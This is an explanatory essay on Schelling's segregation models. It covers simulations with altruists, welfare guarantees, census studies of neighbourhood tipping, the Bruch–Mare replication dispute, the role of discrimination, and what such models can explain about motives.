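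Grauwin and colleagues then let people take others into account. Before moving, each person adds their own gain to some fraction of everyone else's gains and losses. If the fraction is 0, they are selfish, and if it is 1, they count others equally with themselves and move only if it raises total satisfaction.

The researchers found that giving others' gains and losses a weight of 1/(3 − 2m) was enough to produce the ideal city, although someone familiar with Pigou's work might expect that only a weight of 1 would do so. The weight needed is a half when m = 0.5 and a third when m = 0, where a full block is as bad as an empty one.

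When a half-full block of 50 people empties and they scatter across a large city, the first to leave gives up a satisfaction of 1 and the last gives up almost nothing, so on average they give up about 0.5. Each gets about 1 in their new home, so together they gain about 25.

The people still in the block lose about 25 between them as it empties. In the other blocks, each arrival takes 0.01 from each of the 50 people already there, so 50 arrivals take another 25. The movers gain 25 in total, while others lose 50. If movers count those losses at half their size, the gains and losses cancel out, and at any higher weight the block doesn't empty. When m = 0, each arrival does twice as much damage, so others lose 75, and gains and losses break even at a weight of one third.

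On Pigou's roads, by contrast, every bit of consideration for others shortens the average trip, but drivers reach the best pattern only if they count others' delays in full. If they give those delays half weight, two-thirds of them take the narrow road and the average trip takes about 47 minutes, close to the ideal 45.

In the city of blocks, giving a little weight to other people's welfare can have no effect. If m = 0.8, people don't mind full blocks much, and selfish moves fill some blocks completely. Up to a weight of 0.2, those blocks stay full and satisfaction stays at 0.8. The city reaches the ideal pattern only when the weight rises to about 0.71.

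It may also matter who is considerate. In *Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model*, Okada, Inoue and colleagues (2022) gave the highest weight to people in half-full blocks, because they must accept a worse home for the good of others. People in nearly empty blocks need less encouragement, since moving somewhere fuller usually helps both them and the city. The simulated cities reached a good pattern at a lower average weight than when everyone had the same weight.

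### A few altruists

*Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) models a city where most people are completely selfish and a few are altruists, who move only if it raises the city's total satisfaction. The city has 3,240 people living in 36 blocks of 225 flats, so 40% of the flats are occupied. A full block is as bad as an empty one. Without altruists, people crowd into blocks that are about 71% full, and each has a satisfaction of 0.586.

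Altruists leave the crowded blocks because doing so makes the people who stay better off. They gather in one thinly populated block. Once it has enough residents to be more attractive than the crowded blocks, selfish people move in. When it becomes more than half full, the altruists leave for another thinly populated block, where the same thing happens. Each time, the crowded blocks lose residents, until all the occupied blocks are half full and everyone, including the altruists, gets 1.

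According to the researchers' formulas, it takes about 65 altruists to change anything and about 113 to produce the ideal city. Those 113 are 3.5% of the population and would fill half a block. Half a block of altruists would be enough in a city of any size, because they only have to make one block attractive at a time. In a city 100 times larger, 113 altruists would be 0.035% of the population, though they would presumably need much longer.

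Unlike real people, these altruists know exactly how each move would affect everyone in both blocks. Jensen and colleagues add that real people also disagree about what is best for the city. The researchers don't think the model can be applied directly to real places. In *The politics of physicists' social models*, Jensen (2019) goes further and argues that simple models like this can correct people's intuitions but teach them little about actual societies.

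The result partly holds without fixed blocks. In *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model* (Garnier-Brun, Zakine and Benzaquen, 2024), each person looks at how crowded their own surroundings are. Selfish people formed dense clusters even when spreading out evenly would have been better for everyone. In one simulation the researchers turned 12% of the people into altruists, who settled at the edges of the clusters and caused the clusters to spread out. The researchers compare the altruists to surfactants, such as soap, which collect at the surface between two liquids.

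*Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (2020) reports that entirely selfish people can reach the best pattern without help from altruists when the blocks form a star, with one block at the centre.

### Guarantees for any layout

The solvable city has a particular layout and set of preferences. Computer scientists have looked for welfare guarantees that hold for every layout, in models called Schelling games. *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2020) represents places as points joined by lines and measures people's satisfaction by the share of their neighbours who are of their own kind. These people like separation, so the danger is that the layout stops them from getting enough of it.

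With n people, total satisfaction can't exceed n. Bullinger and colleagues proved that some arrangement always achieves at least n/2 − 1, for any layout and any number of people of each kind. They showed that the average total over random placements is at least that high, so at least one arrangement must reach it.

No better guarantee is possible for every layout. If five red and five blue people are all neighbours of each other, each has four like neighbours out of nine, and these fractions add up to about 4.4 however the people are arranged. On other layouts the best total may be much higher, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

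A Pareto optimal arrangement can fall well short of the highest total, as the seven bathers at the beach did. Bullinger and colleagues found that, in the worst cases, the highest total exceeds the Pareto optimal arrangement's total by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

None of this shows that selfish people will find a good arrangement. Other researchers have bounded the price of anarchy in these games, but some of the games may have no equilibrium to measure. Edith Elkind and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can happen when people move to empty places.

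### Moves that go round in circles

Suppose Ann and Bob can each live in the north or the south of a town. Ann wants to live near Bob, and Bob wants to live away from Ann. If both are in the north, Bob moves south. Ann follows, so Bob moves back north, and Ann follows again. Each move made the mover better off, but after four moves they are back where they started. A quantity that rose with every move could not have returned to its starting value, so this situation has no potential function.

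Ann and Bob affect each other in opposite ways. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen found the general condition for a city of blocks with two groups. Their kind of potential function exists if a red resident gains as much when a green neighbour leaves as a green resident of the same block would when a red neighbour leaves. They admit that this may not fit real preferences, since surveys in the United States found that black people favoured mixed areas while white people favoured all-white ones. But the condition matters less when hardly any homes are empty, because then anyone who leaves is replaced and people's satisfaction depends only on how many neighbours are like them.

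If each person looks at the homes around their own instead of at a fixed block, the condition for a potential function is much stricter, because each extra neighbour must always add or subtract the same amount. Zhang avoided this restriction by assuming no empty homes and letting pairs of people swap homes and pay each other.

Similar rules can therefore differ in whether people ever stop moving. Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018), in *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, proved that if people swap homes and want no more than half their neighbours to be like them, every beneficial swap reduces the number of mixed pairs, whatever the layout, so the swapping always ends. But if people move to empty homes, have a favourite location and want between about a third and two-thirds of their neighbours to be like them, they can repeat the same moves endlessly, as Ann and Bob do.

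Adding altruists to a selfish city also removes the potential function, although a city of only altruists or only selfish people has one. The two groups can disagree about whether a move is an improvement, so no single quantity rises with every move that either group chooses. Garnier-Brun and colleagues consider potential functions the exception in social systems. Without one, researchers can still measure how satisfied people are, but they can't predict where the city will settle by maximising a single quantity. They usually have to simulate the moves or find an approximation that behaves as if such a quantity existed.

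## Do real neighbourhoods behave like the models?

In Chicago, every area that was between 25% and 75% nonwhite in 1940 became entirely nonwhite over the next ten years. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) describes Schelling's neighbourhood models as an attempt to find a mechanism that could produce this pattern. Other mechanisms could have produced it too, so the models need checking against what people want, how neighbourhoods change, and how free people were to choose.

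### What people say they want

The best-known evidence on preferences comes from surveys in Detroit in 1976 and 1992. Interviewers showed people cards with 15 houses, with the respondent's own in the middle and black and white families in the other 14 in varying proportions. For each card, they asked whether the person would move there if they found an attractive house they could afford.

In 1976, 71% of white people said they would move to an area that was 7% black. Half said they would move to one that was 21% black, and 26% to one that was 36% black. By 1992, more than 40% said they would move to an area that was 36% black. Almost all black people strongly preferred areas where neither group had an overwhelming majority. In 1976, 37% of black people said they would move to an all-white area, but by 1992 this had fallen to 28%.

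White preferences in Detroit were therefore much stricter than those in Schelling's usual example, where people only refuse to be outnumbered. Half the white respondents turned down the card that was 21% black, even though 11 of the 14 neighbours on it were white. Preferences this strong can keep two groups apart without a long chain of moves to amplify them.

Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, report a Los Angeles survey in which people designed their ideal neighbourhood, with neighbours from four groups. Few wanted to be surrounded by their own group or to have none of it nearby. But 60% of black, 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents wanted at least three of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group. At most two groups can each make up three-eighths of a neighbourhood's residents, so no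 mixture could satisfy most people in all four groups.

Even a wish for equal numbers can separate people if one group is small. Suppose a city has 900 white and 100 black residents, and all the black residents live in areas that are half black. Those areas hold 100 white people, and the other 800 live in areas with no black residents. Researchers often measure separation with the dissimilarity index, the share of either group that would have to move for every area to have the same mix. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.89 here.

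Clark and Fossett simulated a city with three groups of about equal size. Households gave equal weight to the quality of their home, the income of their neighbours and the share of their own group nearby. When households wanted 20% of their neighbours to be from their own group, the groups stayed mixed. When they wanted 40%, which is similar to what people say in surveys, the groups quickly separated, and higher targets made little further difference. An evenly mixed city could give everyone 20% but not 40%, because each group was only about a third of the population.

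People may not act as they tell interviewers they would. *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009) cites Gallup polls in which the share of white people who said they would move if black people came to their neighbourhood in "great numbers" fell from 73% in 1966 to 25% in 1997. The researchers who reported these figures thought the improvement didn't match how often white families still left.

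### A sharp limit or a gradual response?

In 1991 the geographer William Clark argued that people's survey answers resembled the preferences in Schelling's models. According to Bruch and Mare, he assumed that people have a sharp limit. Someone with a limit of 50% considers all neighbourhoods with more than that share of their own group equally good, and all those with less equally bad. Bruch and Mare thought people were more likely to respond gradually, with each extra neighbour from their own group making a place slightly more attractive.

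They tested the difference on a board with 250,000 homes, 15% of them empty, and equal numbers of black and white residents. The board started evenly mixed. Over a million turns, residents compared their own home with the empty ones, judging each by the 24 homes around it. They usually picked a more attractive place but sometimes, by chance, a less attractive one.

The groups separated when preferences had a sharp limit, but when preferences were gradual, the dissimilarity index levelled off at about 0.1. Bruch and Mare's explanation was that, with gradual preferences, a white person who happens to move into a mostly black area makes it slightly more attractive to other white people, so another is more likely to follow. With a sharp limit, one newcomer rarely changes anyone's opinion of the area. Because the survey answers looked gradual, Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone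 might not explain the segregation of American cities.

The main result of Bruch and Mare's article was wrong, although the article won three prizes from sociologists. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) report in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* that they could not reproduce it. They had two programmers write the model separately in different languages, and the two versions gave matching results. Mare eventually told them that he and Bruch had made an error.

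The corrected model's results depend on how much weight people give to their neighbours' colour, compared with chance. At a weight of 0, people choose at random, and at a very high weight they always choose the place they like best. Bruch and Mare had published the result for a weight of 1. At that weight, a person with a sharp limit, choosing between equal numbers of good and bad places, picks a bad one 27% of the time. Van de Rijt and colleagues compared this to choosing a home by throwing darts at a map.

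To see why the weight matters, suppose a city has only two neighbourhoods, one 80% white and 20% black and the other the reverse. Everyone has gradual preferences and chooses again in each round. If the weight is *b*, a white person is e^(0.6*b*) times as likely to choose the mostly white neighbourhood as the other, because the two neighbourhoods' white shares differ by 0.6.

| Weight on neighbours' colour | White people choosing the 80% white area in the next round | Share of white people there in the end |
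|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 93% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% |

At a weight of 1, people choose so randomly that the white share of one area falls from 80% to 65%. This makes the two areas more alike, so the next round of choices is even closer to random, and the city ends up evenly mixed. At a weight of 3, the white share rises instead, and the areas grow further apart. The outcome switches at a weight of 2.

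On the large board, gradual preferences kept the groups mixed only at weights of about 1 or less. At weights above 5, they produced more segregation than a sharp limit did. Survey answers from white people in Los Angeles and Boston imply a weight of about 11.

In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) published corrected results and accepted that the preferences in the Detroit surveys were consistent with high segregation. They still think the form of people's preferences matters, because chance moves add up when preferences are gradual but mostly don't when there is a sharp limit. They also dispute that gradual preferences lead to more segregation in the long run when the weight is high. They think the city only becomes segregated faster, since people in a 60% white area will still move to an 80% white one.

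The two sides also disagree about people who like an even mixture best. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such people separate if they respond gradually and rarely choose by chance, but stay mixed if they are equally content with any share of their own group between a quarter and three-quarters. Bruch and Mare replied that this result holds only under a narrow set of assumptions, and that the preferences of black people in Detroit were consistent with very little segregation.

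So Schelling's result requires people to care enough about their neighbours' colour, but not to have a sharp limit. The surveys may exaggerate how much they care, because the neighbourhoods on the cards differed only in colour, while real ones also differ in price, schools and distance from work. Bruch and Mare say that their research on actual moves in Los Angeles led to similar conclusions about preferences, which makes this less of a worry.

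### Tipping in the census

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping in American census records from 1970 to 2000. They used up to 40,000 census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people each, in more than 100 metropolitan areas. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic white people as minority residents. They then measured the change in each tract's white population over each decade as a percentage of the tract's total population at the start of that decade.

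Unlike Schelling's model of a single neighbourhood with a boundary, their theory includes house prices. As more minority families want homes in a mostly white area, they outbid the white families who are least keen to stay. At first the mixture is stable, and the minority share rises only as fast as minority demand does. Beyond some share, each new minority family lowers what white families will pay by so much that no mixture can last, and the area moves towards having only minority residents.

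In most cities, the white population grew faster than average in tracts with few minority residents and more slowly in tracts with many. Card and colleagues defined the tipping point as the minority share at which growth matched the city's average, then checked whether growth dropped abruptly there. Using the same tracts for both steps could have led them to mistake a chance dip for tipping, so they located the point using a random two-thirds of each city's tracts and measured the drop in the other third.

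| Decade | Average tipping point (minority share) | Drop in white population growth just past it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 11.9% | 12.1 |
| 1980s | 13.5% | 13.6 |
| 1990s | 14.5% | 7.3 |

In a tract of 4,000 people, the drop in the 1970s means about 480 fewer white residents at the end of the decade than if the tract had been just below the tipping point. Most cities had tipping points at minority shares between 5% and 20%. Chicago's was about 5% in 1970 and Los Angeles's about 15%. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, the growth of the white population changed smoothly with the minority share, with no sign of tipping.

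These drops are much smaller than the collapse in Schelling's model, in which one group leaves completely. In the 1970s, the white population of tracts that started out between 20% and 40% minority hardly changed on average. Tipping also often meant that white people stopped moving in, not that they fled. In tracts with open land, builders put up far fewer homes once the minority share had passed the tipping point, and the total population grew more slowly. Minority residents replaced white ones one for one only in fully built-up tracts, where the drop in the 1990s was 4.7 points. Rents barely changed at the tipping point.

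Card and colleagues also checked whether white attitudes affected tipping points, using national survey questions about interracial marriage, whether white people had a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods, and similar subjects. White people were least tolerant in Memphis and most tolerant in San Diego. Other things being equal, this gap in attitudes corresponded to a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego. This is some of the best evidence that preferences affect where tipping happens.

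In the 1970s and 1980s, the drop was over 30 points in tracts whose closest neighbours had not passed the tipping point, and close to zero in others. This does not fit another explanation for these patterns, that a city's black district simply expanded into the tracts next to it. Card and colleagues think the difference arises because people's idea of their neighbourhood extends beyond one tract, so the share in their own tract matters less if the surrounding tracts have already tipped. In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) point out that most economists ignore these effects from nearby areas. They combine Schelling's bounded neighbourhood and his checkerboard in one model to compare them with census data from the same three decades.

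In a second paper from 2008, Card and colleagues found that tipping works in only one direction. In Schelling's model, an unstable mixture can become all white or all black. But in the census data, neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, so a neighbourhood with a small minority could stay mixed.

### Easterly's objection

Easterly used the same census data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He fitted a smooth curve relating a tract's white share in 1970 to the change in that share by 2000. If Schelling's model were right, mostly white tracts should have stayed mostly white or become whiter, while tracts below some share should have lost most of their white residents.

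Instead, white shares fell almost everywhere. Easterly's formula predicts that a tract that was 85% white in 1970 would lose about 28 percentage points, an all-white tract about 16, and a half-white tract about 13. He then let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, and only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. When he allowed for income and population density, the curve had a tipping point only for neighbourhoods with very high incomes and very low density, and only six tracts in the country met those conditions.

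Easterly thought neighbourhoods changed mainly because white people were moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs. Density predicted the change in white share better than any other variable he tried. About one tract in seven went from a white majority to a nonwhite majority during those 30 years, but not in the way the tipping model predicts.

The two studies partly disagree because they measured different things. Between 1970 and 2000, the white population of these areas grew by 15% while the nonwhite population nearly tripled. A tract's white share can therefore fall without any white residents leaving. If 20 nonwhite people move into a tract of 100 white people, its white share drops from 100% to 83%. Card and colleagues avoided this problem by counting white residents and comparing each tract with the rest of its city.

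A smooth curve can also hide a sudden drop, especially if the drop comes at 5% in one city and 20% in another. The largest losses Easterly found were in tracts about 15% nonwhite, which is close to Card and colleagues' average tipping point, so his results may include tipping that his method could not detect. But Easterly is right that an abrupt drop at one point doesn't confirm the rest of Schelling's account. In his example, white people fall into three groups with very different limits, so the neighbourhood has three tipping points, and passing one only moves it to another stable mixture.

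The two studies support a weaker form of tipping than Schelling's. Growth in the white population often dropped at a particular minority share, but most neighbourhoods past that point didn't lose all their white residents within a decade.

Easterly's data begin in 1970, and he says tipping may describe earlier decades better. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) applied Card and colleagues' method to six American cities in the 1930s and again from 1970 to 2010. They found that white departures from neighbourhoods that had tipped were highest in the 1970s. Tipping therefore varied over time, and it also occurred after the law banned landlords and sellers from discriminating.

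### Was segregation imposed?

All of Schelling's models assume that people can move anywhere they like and can afford, but black Americans could not do so for much of the twentieth century. Many property deeds barred owners from selling to black buyers, and courts enforced these clauses until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1948. From 1934 the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages, which made them much cheaper, but it usually refused to insure them in black areas. Congress did not ban discrimination in most sales and rentals until 1968.

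Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes fellow blogger Kieran Healy's complaint that people use tipping models to explain segregation that was in fact "actively enforced and collectively sustained". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model*, a page of his online notebooks, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how American segregation began.

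The surveys support this view. Schelling explained that complete segregation can last because somebody has to move first and nobody will. But in 1976 more than a third of black people in Detroit said they would move to an all-white area if they found a house they liked and could afford. If they had been free to do so, few areas should have stayed all-white. Yet in 1970, nearly half the tracts in Card and colleagues' sample were less than 5% minority. Some families couldn't afford to move there, but something else was probably also keeping people out.

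Exclusion may also have influenced preferences. A black family might avoid a white area because it expects hostility, which Clark and Fossett list as a possible reason for wanting to live near one's own group. Schelling similarly wrote in 1971 that fear of punishment can control people's behaviour whether or not the fear is justified. A survey would record the family's answer as a preference, although it is partly a response to threats. A simulation that uses this preference therefore still includes some of the effects of discrimination.

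On the other side, Clark and Fossett argue that choice helps to maintain segregation now that the legal barriers are gone. They point to well-off black suburbs, which grew while middle-class black families were gaining options and all-white areas were disappearing. They also note that minority groups live apart from each other as well as from white people, which discrimination by white people doesn't predict. In their simulations, ordinary preferences produce both patterns without any discrimination.

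This shows that choice could maintain segregation, but not how much segregation it actually maintains. Clark and Fossett accept that stereotypes and prejudice persist and that other causes also operate. They dispute the idea that cities would quickly integrate if discrimination ended, and the surveys support them.

### Income

If black families are poorer on average and homes of similar price stand together, the groups will live partly apart even if nobody considers colour when choosing a home. In Clark and Fossett's simulated city, two of the three groups earned 30% less than the third. At the start of the simulation, this difference alone had separated rich from poor sharply but the ethnic groups only modestly, because many people in the poorer groups earned more than many in the richer one.

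Income still affects how groups respond to each other. Card and colleagues found that tipping points were lower in cities where white people earned more and higher in cities where black and Hispanic people earned more. If all groups' incomes rose together, the effects roughly cancelled out.

Schelling thought that if people noticed darker-skinned people were poorer on average, they might begin to treat colour as a sign of poverty and avoid neighbours on that basis. The avoidance might remain even if the income gap closed. He also gave an example with no income gap. If black people and white people go to different churches and advertise rooms on their church noticeboards, they will rent to members of their own group without meaning to exclude anybody.

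### How much can individual choice explain?

There may be no single answer to what percentage of segregation each cause produces. Clark and Fossett explain that adding one cause to a model with no others can have a large effect, while removing the same cause from a model with several usually has a small one. Suppose exclusion alone would give a city a dissimilarity index of 0.7, preferences alone would give 0.6, and both together give 0.75. Ending exclusion would lower the index by only 0.15, and changing preferences while exclusion continued would lower it by only 0.05. These small drops make each cause look unimportant, but either one alone could produce most of the segregation.

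The answer also depends on the period. Before 1968, law, lenders and organised residents kept black families out of most white areas, so a model of free choice can't explain why those areas were white. It may help to explain what happened in the areas that black families could enter. In 1940s Chicago, black families were competing for homes in a small part of the city, and white residents could leave for places that kept black people out. Under those conditions, a mixed neighbourhood would have changed quickly even if its white residents had been fairly tolerant.

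The evidence for the role of choice is strongest in the 1970s and 1980s, when discrimination was illegal, though still practised, and growth in the white population dropped by 12 to 14 percentage points at the tipping point. The drop affected only tracts that passed that point. In 1970 the average tipping point was a minority share of about 12%, and nearly half of all tracts were less than 5% minority, so tipping better explains why mixed neighbourhoods were hard to sustain than why so many neighbourhoods were white.

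By the 1990s the drop had halved and white people were expressing more tolerant views to interviewers. Easterly reports that the dissimilarity index between white and nonwhite Americans fell from 0.75 in 1970 to 0.53 in 2000. Part of that fall may reflect the arrival of other groups, since only about half of the nonwhite population was black by 2000. Individual choices of the kind Schelling described push groups apart, so they would have slowed the fall and could not have caused it.

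## Can motives be read back from the pattern?

In the abstract of his 1971 paper, Schelling warned that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns". For example, the fact that two groups live apart does not show that their members want to, because different motives can produce the same pattern. People with the same motives can also produce different patterns.

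College professors often live close together. Schelling gave several possible reasons. A college may own houses and let only its staff live in them. Professors have similar incomes, and houses of similar price stand together. Some professors like having academic neighbours. And people looking for a house hear about vacancies from colleagues, who mention homes near their own. Any of these would cluster the professors' homes, but only one is a wish to live among professors.

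The University of Helsinki lecture notes give an example of one motive that leads to different patterns. Ten people trade in pairs, and each accepts money as long as nobody has refused theirs. If nobody ever refuses, money works. But if one person refuses it by mistake, two people refuse it in the next round, the one who made the mistake and the one whose money was refused. If those two trade with two others, four people refuse in the round after that, and then eight could refuse. A visitor might think that these people had always distrusted money, although they follow the same rule as people in a town where nobody made the mistake.

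### The empty front rows

At least five rules for choosing a seat would each leave the front of a lecture hall empty. The rules lead to different behaviour while the hall is filling, or when someone changes the hall.

| Rule each person follows | What would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Sit as near the rear as possible | The back row fills first, and nobody reacts to where later arrivals sit |
| Sit behind everyone else | People change seats when somebody sits down behind them, if there is room further back |
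| Sit near other people | Seats fill around the first arrivals, even if those people sit at the front |
| Walk as little as possible | Opening doors at the front fills the front rows |
| Sit where one usually sits | New doors change nothing at first, and people used to other halls sit elsewhere |

Looking at the building may be enough to reject the walking rule, which leaves the front rows empty only if the doors are at the back. A photograph of the full hall isn't enough for the other tests, which require somebody to watch people arrive or to change something. According to the University of Helsinki notes, people who study only the equilibrium overlook how it came about and may attribute the wrong motive to those in it.

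Ruoff and Schneider's film of students arriving for a lecture in Konstanz helps in inferring motives because it shows the order in which seats filled. Both the distance from the door and the position of the early groups affected that order, so more than one motive was probably at work. But a student who sits near the door out of habit looks the same on film as one who dislikes walking.

### Guessing what the stars and zeros wanted

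Schelling set his readers a similar puzzle by showing them the final state of one of his checkerboards and inviting them to guess what its people had demanded. These people were the ones who wanted three neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to the other group. But the board looked very like the earlier one, where everyone insisted that at least half their neighbours be like them, so a reader might have guessed that the demand was slightly lower than that.

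These two motives lead to different behaviour when the neighbours change. Suppose a person has three like neighbours, two unlike neighbours and three empty squares around them, and two people from the other group move into empty squares. Someone who demands that at least half their neighbours be like them will leave, because only three of the seven now are. Someone who wants three like neighbours still has them and stays. A map of where everybody ended up doesn't show who left at that moment.

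In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012) gave people a motive that sounds like the opposite of wanting to live apart. Their simulated city has 1,225 squares and 498 people, split equally among three types. Each person wants their own type to make up less than a third of everyone within a certain distance. Anyone dissatisfied moves a random distance of up to ten squares in a random direction.

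When people looked between 5 and 24 squares in every direction, the city always settled, typically with the three types in clusters. The clusters were largest, at about 33 people, when people looked about 16 squares away. They disappeared only when everyone could see the whole city. Each type was then exactly a third of the people in view, so nobody was ever satisfied.

The clusters form because people care about a wide area, not only their immediate neighbours. Someone who looks eight squares in every direction sees about 80 people, and is content if no more than about 26 are of their own type. Those 26 can all live side by side. People of the same type who live close together see nearly the same area, so a place that suits one tends to suit the others. Muldoon and colleagues concluded that the clustering depends on this overlap.

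They doubt that any real population has these preferences, and chose them as a severe test of whether segregation would still appear. But the resulting pattern contains a clue to the motive. When people looked as far as eight squares, the types were separated at distances up to about 5.5 squares but more mixed than chance at eight squares, the distance at which people were trying to be outnumbered. A researcher who measured mixing at only one distance could easily miss this.

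The lines and empty areas on Schelling's board for people who wanted some mixing also gave clues to their motives. So a detailed enough pattern can sometimes rule out a motive, which is presumably why he wrote "usually".

### Mild preferences are not proved either

The lesson people take from the checkerboard model, in Hegselmann's words, is that massive segregation "does not necessarily require massively segregationist preferences". Strong preferences lead to segregation too, so we can't conclude from a city's segregation that its residents have mild preferences.

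Suppose a city becomes segregated 90% of the time if its people have mild preferences and 95% of the time if they have strong ones. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then learns that the city is segregated, should raise their estimate of the chance of strong preferences only from 50% to about 51%. Other evidence can be far more informative. Mild preferences might have been enough to segregate Detroit, but the surveys there showed that many white residents had stronger ones.

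In this example, finding a mixed city would be more informative, because it is twice as likely if preferences are mild (10% against 5%). It would raise the chance of mild preferences from 50% to 67%. But even a mixed city can be full of intolerant people, as in the versions of the checkerboard where unhappy residents find no square good enough to move to.

Tipping points are also hard to interpret, because the least tolerant people leave first. If white residents begin to leave an area when it is 12% black, the typical white resident's limit may be higher than 12%.

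### What does the model explain?

If we can't infer from the checkerboard what people in a real city want, it isn't obvious what it explains about the city. The economist Robert Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, considers two claims Schelling might have been making. The weaker is that segregation could occur, that mild preferences could exist, and that they could cause the segregation. The stronger is that all of this actually happens in real cities.

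Schelling's 1978 book partly supports the weaker reading. He wrote that such exercises can discredit statements beginning "It stands to reason that", and can persuade us that certain mechanisms "could work". But Sugden thinks Schelling was also proposing an explanation, because he spent so many pages on real cases. One was the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, where players might be happy at a mixed table but uncomfortable joining six players of the other colour. Someone who only wanted to refute a general claim would not need to persuade readers that real people feel this way.

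Sugden compares the checkerboard to the real cities from which people generalise. Somebody who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces probably operate there. He thinks an imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning that it could have been real. He likens such a city to a realistic novel, in which invented characters behave as real people would. A model is credible if its assumptions fit together and agree with what is known about people. Since real and imaginary cities both have segregated areas with shifting boundaries, he finds it credible that the same causes produce them.

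This last step is the weakest, because it infers similar causes from similar effects, which Schelling warned against. The city of minority-seekers is segregated too. Sugden could reply that such a city isn't credible, since few people want to be in the smallest minority, while there is independent evidence that many have at least a mild preference for their own group. But the inference then depends on that evidence about people, not on the resemblance between the two cities. Credibility also doesn't exclude the rival explanation, organised discrimination, which American courts and lenders supported for decades.

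The philosopher Uskali Mäki sees the checkerboard as more like a laboratory experiment. Schelling left out collective action, zoning and large differences in income and price, much as an experimenter controls everything except the cause under study. This leaves one causal link, between preferences and where people live. Sugden objects that Schelling built his city from scratch rather than simplifying a real one, and asks what anyone would have to remove from Norwich to turn it into a checkerboard. Even if Mäki is right, isolating a cause doesn't show how much it matters when the others are present, and the effects of the different causes of segregation don't simply add together.

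Philosophers distinguish between a how-possibly explanation, which shows that something could come about in a certain way, and a how-actually explanation, which shows that it did. Ravichandran (2026) illustrates this distinction with Schelling's model in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis in computer science. On a board of 51 by 51 squares, people who want 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with nearly 70%. Ravichandran takes this to show that preferences alone could segregate a city, but warns readers not to conclude that they do. He quotes Michael Weisberg, one of the three researchers who simulated the minority-seekers, who says the model explains a real city's segregation if the people there follow something like its procedure.

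Ravichandran still thinks how-possibly explanations are valuable, and refers readers to the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat. They argue that a model like Schelling's adds to the menu of possible explanations. An investigator who knew only of prejudice and organised exclusion would blame one of them for any segregated city. The model gives the investigator another possible cause to check, which improves their understanding even if preferences turn out not to be the cause in that city.

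A model doesn't have to meet a very demanding standard to count as a possible explanation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) grades models by how plausible they are as explanations. At the lowest level, the simulation only has to be fully defined. At the next, it has to generate the pattern of interest, and others have to be able to reproduce it. Schelling's model passes both, supposedly because it "always produces segregated neighborhoods". That claim is too strong, since Boke and colleagues found versions in which the groups never clearly separate. Even a model that always produced segregated neighborhoods could do so through a different mechanism from the real one.

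Jensen, the physicist who worked on the cities with altruists, accepts that Schelling's model shows we cannot deduce individual racism from a segregated city. But he argues that the model "says nothing about the actual urban segregation", because one can always invent simple individuals whose behaviour would produce a given result. Followers of Descartes, for example, explained the sourness of lemons by supposing that lemon atoms had tiny needles.

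Jensen also doubts that social patterns usually have one essential cause. A strike may start because an employer introduces new technology while wages stagnate, or because the employer stops overtime and outsources work. So stagnant wages are neither necessary for a strike nor enough to start one. Social data are also noisy, so several simple models with different mechanisms can fit them equally well.

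His objection is good against anyone who relies on the pattern alone. But the comparison with lemons is only partly fair, because Descartes' followers couldn't examine the atoms, whereas researchers can ask people where they would live and watch where they go.

### Evidence about motives

Surveys are the most direct source of evidence about motives, but their questions have to distinguish between motives. On the Detroit cards, every house had a black or a white family in it, so a card with one fewer white family had one more black family. A white respondent who rejected a card might have wanted more white neighbours or fewer black ones. Cards with some empty houses could help tell these apart, as the empty squares do on Schelling's board.

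Surveys could also ask people what they count as their neighbourhood. Jensen notes that teenagers at a local school, adults who work elsewhere and retired people who stay at home all day probably experience segregation differently. The minority-seekers' clusters depended on how far people looked, so the area people have in mind can matter as much as their preferences.

Experiments can test a motive by changing one thing, such as opening the front doors of a lecture hall, and seeing whether people respond as predicted. If a model implies that the ages of the people someone mixes with affect their decisions, Ravichandran suggests comparing people whose contacts differ in age, or rearranging groups to see the effect. A model can describe existing behaviour well and still fail this test. Ravichandran and a lab partner once built a LEGO lift and found that a simple model mostly matched its movements.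 But when they used the model to design a controller, it "failed miserably", and they succeeded only with a more complex model.

Individual moving histories would show who left, when, and what had just changed around them. They also need to include where else each family could have gone because, as Schelling stressed, tolerance is a comparison. Suppose two white families on the same street feel the same about their black neighbours, but only one can afford a house in another area it likes. If that family moves, a record of the moves alone would make it look less tolerant than the other.

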